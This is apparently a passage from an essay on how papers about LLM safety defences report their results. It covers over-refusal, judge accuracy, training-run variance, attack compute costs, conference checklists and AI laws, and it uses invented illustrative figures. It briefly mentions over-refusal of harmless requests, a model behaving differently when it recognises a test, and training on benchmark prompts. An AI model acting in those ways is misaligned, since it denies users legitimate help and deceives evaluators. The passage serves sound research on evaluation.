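| Refusals, 500 harmless requests that look harmful | 6.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | Refusing anything alarming | One answer per prompt |
| Refusals, 500 everyday requests | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | Refusals for unforeseen reasons | One answer per prompt |
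| Accuracy, 1,000 maths problems | 70.0% | 69.5% | 70.0% | A loss on the usual test | One answer per problem |
| Accuracy, 500 programming problems | 48.0% | 47.2% | 42.0% | A loss on other tasks | One answer per problem |
| Harmful answers, blunt requests, range over five seeds | – | 4.0% to 6.5% | 1.5% to 3.5% | A lucky training run | Four more training runs per method |
| Harmful answers, blunt requests, with both methods set to refuse 19% of the harmless requests that look harmful | – | 2.5% | 2.0% | An unfair choice of operating point | Several training runs per method |

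Some rows support the new method. Both judges give the same ranking, and the new method's worst run is safer than the simple remedy's best run.

Other rows show drawbacks that the two original results did not. The model now refuses 95 of the 500 harmless requests that look harmful, up from 30. It also solves 30 fewer programming problems. If it lost 55 correct answers and gained 25, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from 2.5 to 9.5 percentage points, so the loss would be unlikely to be due to chance alone.

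The benefit also looks smaller. Suppose the judge had flagged 22 of the new method's answers in the hand-checked sample. People found 32 harmful ones, so the judge missed at least ten. The simple remedy gave 31 harmful answers to the same requests, so the new method has no lead there. The last row compares the two methods when they refuse harmless requests equally often. Most of the new method's lead on blunt requests then disappears, because it gives eight harmful answers to 400 prompts and the simple remedy gives ten. Most developers would now choose the simple remedy.

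A note under the table should give the model and judge settings, and the number of settings the team tried for each method. Papers on safety-preserving fine-tuning also need a column for well-tuned plain fine-tuning and a row for the user's task. Papers on tamper resistance should report the worst result from a stated search over attacks, including the number of steps, batch size and learning rate. A paper that claims capability did not fall needs a non-inferiority test.

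Yu and colleagues recommend that a paper's conclusions call a result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, because it describes one set of prompts. They also recommend stating which risks a benchmark leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed documented such limits.

### Which results are expensive

Testing for over-refusal takes little computing. A model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. If each answer is 500 tokens long, as Beyer and colleagues assume, answering 1,000 harmless prompts once each would take 500,000 passes. The widely used attack mentioned earlier needs 256,000 passes for each harmful prompt, and another needs about 60,000. For a team that already attacks 100 harmful prompts, the over-refusal test would add about 2% more passes if the team uses the first attack,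 or 8% if it uses the second.

A second judge also costs little, since it scores answers that already exist.

Training runs are the main expense. Suppose a paper compares four methods, tries eight settings for each, and then trains the chosen version of each with four more seeds. That takes 48 training runs, compared with four if the team trains each method once. Fraser and colleagues paid about $38 for one of their runs through OpenAI's service. At that price, the cost would rise from about $150 to $1,800. Repeating everything for three models and seven tasks, the range that *DataRx* covered, would take 1,008 runs and cost about $38,000. Larger models would cost more. A paper could reasonably limit the repeat runs to its main comparison.

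A small laboratory could report less and still show the main costs:

- **Training:** one model and two methods, the new one and a simple remedy, with four settings each and three seeds for the chosen setting. This takes 12 runs, or about $455 at the same price.
- **Harmful prompts:** two complete public sets, two judges, and 100 answers each from the starting model and the new one for people to read. These should include answers that the judge labelled safe.
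- **Harmless prompts:** XSTest's 250, the larger CoCoNot contrast set and a few hundred everyday requests.
- **Capability:** the usual test plus one on a different kind of task, in which the model has to write out a long answer.
- **Other rivals:** published settings, which the paper clearly labels as untuned.

This version can't show which method is better when their results are close. If the harmful-answer rate varied across seeds with a standard deviation of three points, as in the earlier invented example, three runs of each method would leave a margin of error of 4.8 points on the difference between them. The paper's conclusion should also name the one model tested, because the results may not hold for others.

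### Why papers leave these results out

Convention explains much of why papers miss the costs of their methods. Reusing a rival's prompts and metrics lets a team compare its results directly with earlier ones, which is a good reason to do it even though the team inherits the gaps in them. Attacks and training can also use up the computing budget before anyone considers testing harmless prompts.

Conference rules add to the pressure to put cost results in the appendix. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, limits the main text of a submission to nine pages but puts no limit on appendices. In its template, NeurIPS advises authors to treat the appendix as "optional reading" for reviewers and says that critical experiments supporting the main claims don't belong there. An over-refusal test may limit a claim instead of supporting it, so authors could reasonably think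 that the rule doesn't apply to the test.

NeurIPS also asks reviewers whether a submission handles a difficult task better than earlier work. If one team reports over-refusal and its rivals don't, its method may look worse only because its drawbacks are visible. Even honest teams then have a reason to wait for others to report first. A mandatory reporting rule would remove this disadvantage, which is a strong argument for the one Beyer and colleagues propose.

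Shared toolkits could make complete reporting easier, but many researchers still write their own code. Beyer and colleagues say the toolkits are often inflexible, unreliable or hard to learn, and academics get little career reward for maintaining them. Beyer and colleagues also found that widely used attack code, including HarmBench's, often failed to exclude text that no ordinary user could send. Such a mistake affects every paper that relies on the toolkit, although one correction can fix it for everyone.

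Re-tests are hard to publish for a different reason. NeurIPS accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, but it tells reviewers to hold them to a high standard and to expect something surprising. A careful re-test that found a modest, predictable cost would probably not meet that standard. But NeurIPS also has a separate call for reproducibility studies, open to papers that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has accepted. Hugging Face's *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors* invites people and their AI agents to reproduce papers from ICML 2026, another major conference, and to publish a log of each attempt. Agents could make re-tests much less work, but someone would still have to pay for the training runs.

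### What conferences and laws require

NeurIPS rejects without review any submission that lacks its checklist. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each question and briefly justify each answer. The questions cover training settings and how the authors chose them, error bars, computing resources, and whether the claims in the abstract match the results. NeurIPS also asks authors to state what kind of variation their error bars represent and whether the project used more computing than the published experiments, for example on failed attempts.

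The NeurIPS checklist accepts "no" as an answer on error bars if authors explain that repeat runs would take too much compute. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but doesn't require it, although they must offer some reasonable way to reproduce the results. No question on the checklist covers over-refusal, the accuracy of a judge or the tuning of competing methods. The closest is the question about claims, which a reviewer could use to challenge an abstract that calls a method "free" on the basis of one capability test.

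ICML sets the same deadline for supplementary material as for the paper, and tells authors not to link to public code because the link could reveal their identity to reviewers. Beyer and colleagues say that NeurIPS and ICLR have begun to include guidelines on reproducibility. They want rules written for each subfield, because people are less likely to take a general rule seriously when it doesn't fit their work.

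The law gives little guidance on what makes an evaluation valid. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as one indicator for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, and warn that such classifications may mean little if the benchmarks don't measure the risk. Article 55 requires the providers of those models to evaluate them with standardised protocols. Khan and Hadfield-Menell say that frameworks like Article 55 and SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, often don't specify what counts as valid evidence. Where they don't, a developer can choose the prompts, the judge and the cutoff it uses to support its own safety claim.

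Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that standards bodies set minimum expectations, such as checked judges and numbered versions of each protocol. The two laws are aimed at companies that develop large models, so even with these standards, what a university team reports about its defence would still depend on the rules of its conference or journal.

### Objections to a common standard

One objection is that the field isn't ready for a standard. People disagree about what counts as harmful, and a judge that works well today may fail on later models' answers. Using the same test for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, a list of refusal phrases can miss many more refusals from one model than from another.

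This is a good argument against requiring one judge or one prompt set, but a weaker one against requiring certain kinds of result. Under the table above, papers must report over-refusal, but researchers choose the harmless prompts. Figures from different papers therefore won't be directly comparable. Adding one common prompt set and judge to each team's own choices would help.

Teams can also game a reporting standard. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, and both Yu and colleagues and Ulurmak and Kurban apply it to AI benchmarks. If every paper had to report results on XSTest, more teams would have a reason to train on its prompts, as DeepRefusal's developers did. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new test prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter. Reporting harmful answers and over-refusal together also helps, because a model that refuses more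 gives fewer harmful answers but rejects more harmless requests. Neither step would expose a model that behaved differently when it recognised a test. Because of this possibility, Beyer and colleagues ask whether researchers should study models' internal workings instead.

The most optimistic objection is that fields make progress even with poor metrics. Beyer and colleagues raise it against their own position, citing evidence that model design improvements developed on one dataset often carry over to different data. They also note that image generation advanced rapidly while researchers criticised its standard metrics. Salaudeen and colleagues credit shared benchmarks with helping universities and companies agree on how to measure progress.

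But the precedent from research on defences is less encouraging. Researchers have tried for about a decade to protect image classifiers from inputs designed to fool them. Beyer and colleagues describe the problem as still largely unsolved, and attribute this partly to faulty tests that hid which defences worked. Neither history is a controlled experiment, so they can't show how much better metrics would have helped. The cases of progress also depend on scores that rise with the quality people want. A harmful-answer rate alone isn't such a score, because a model can do perfectly on it by refusing every request.
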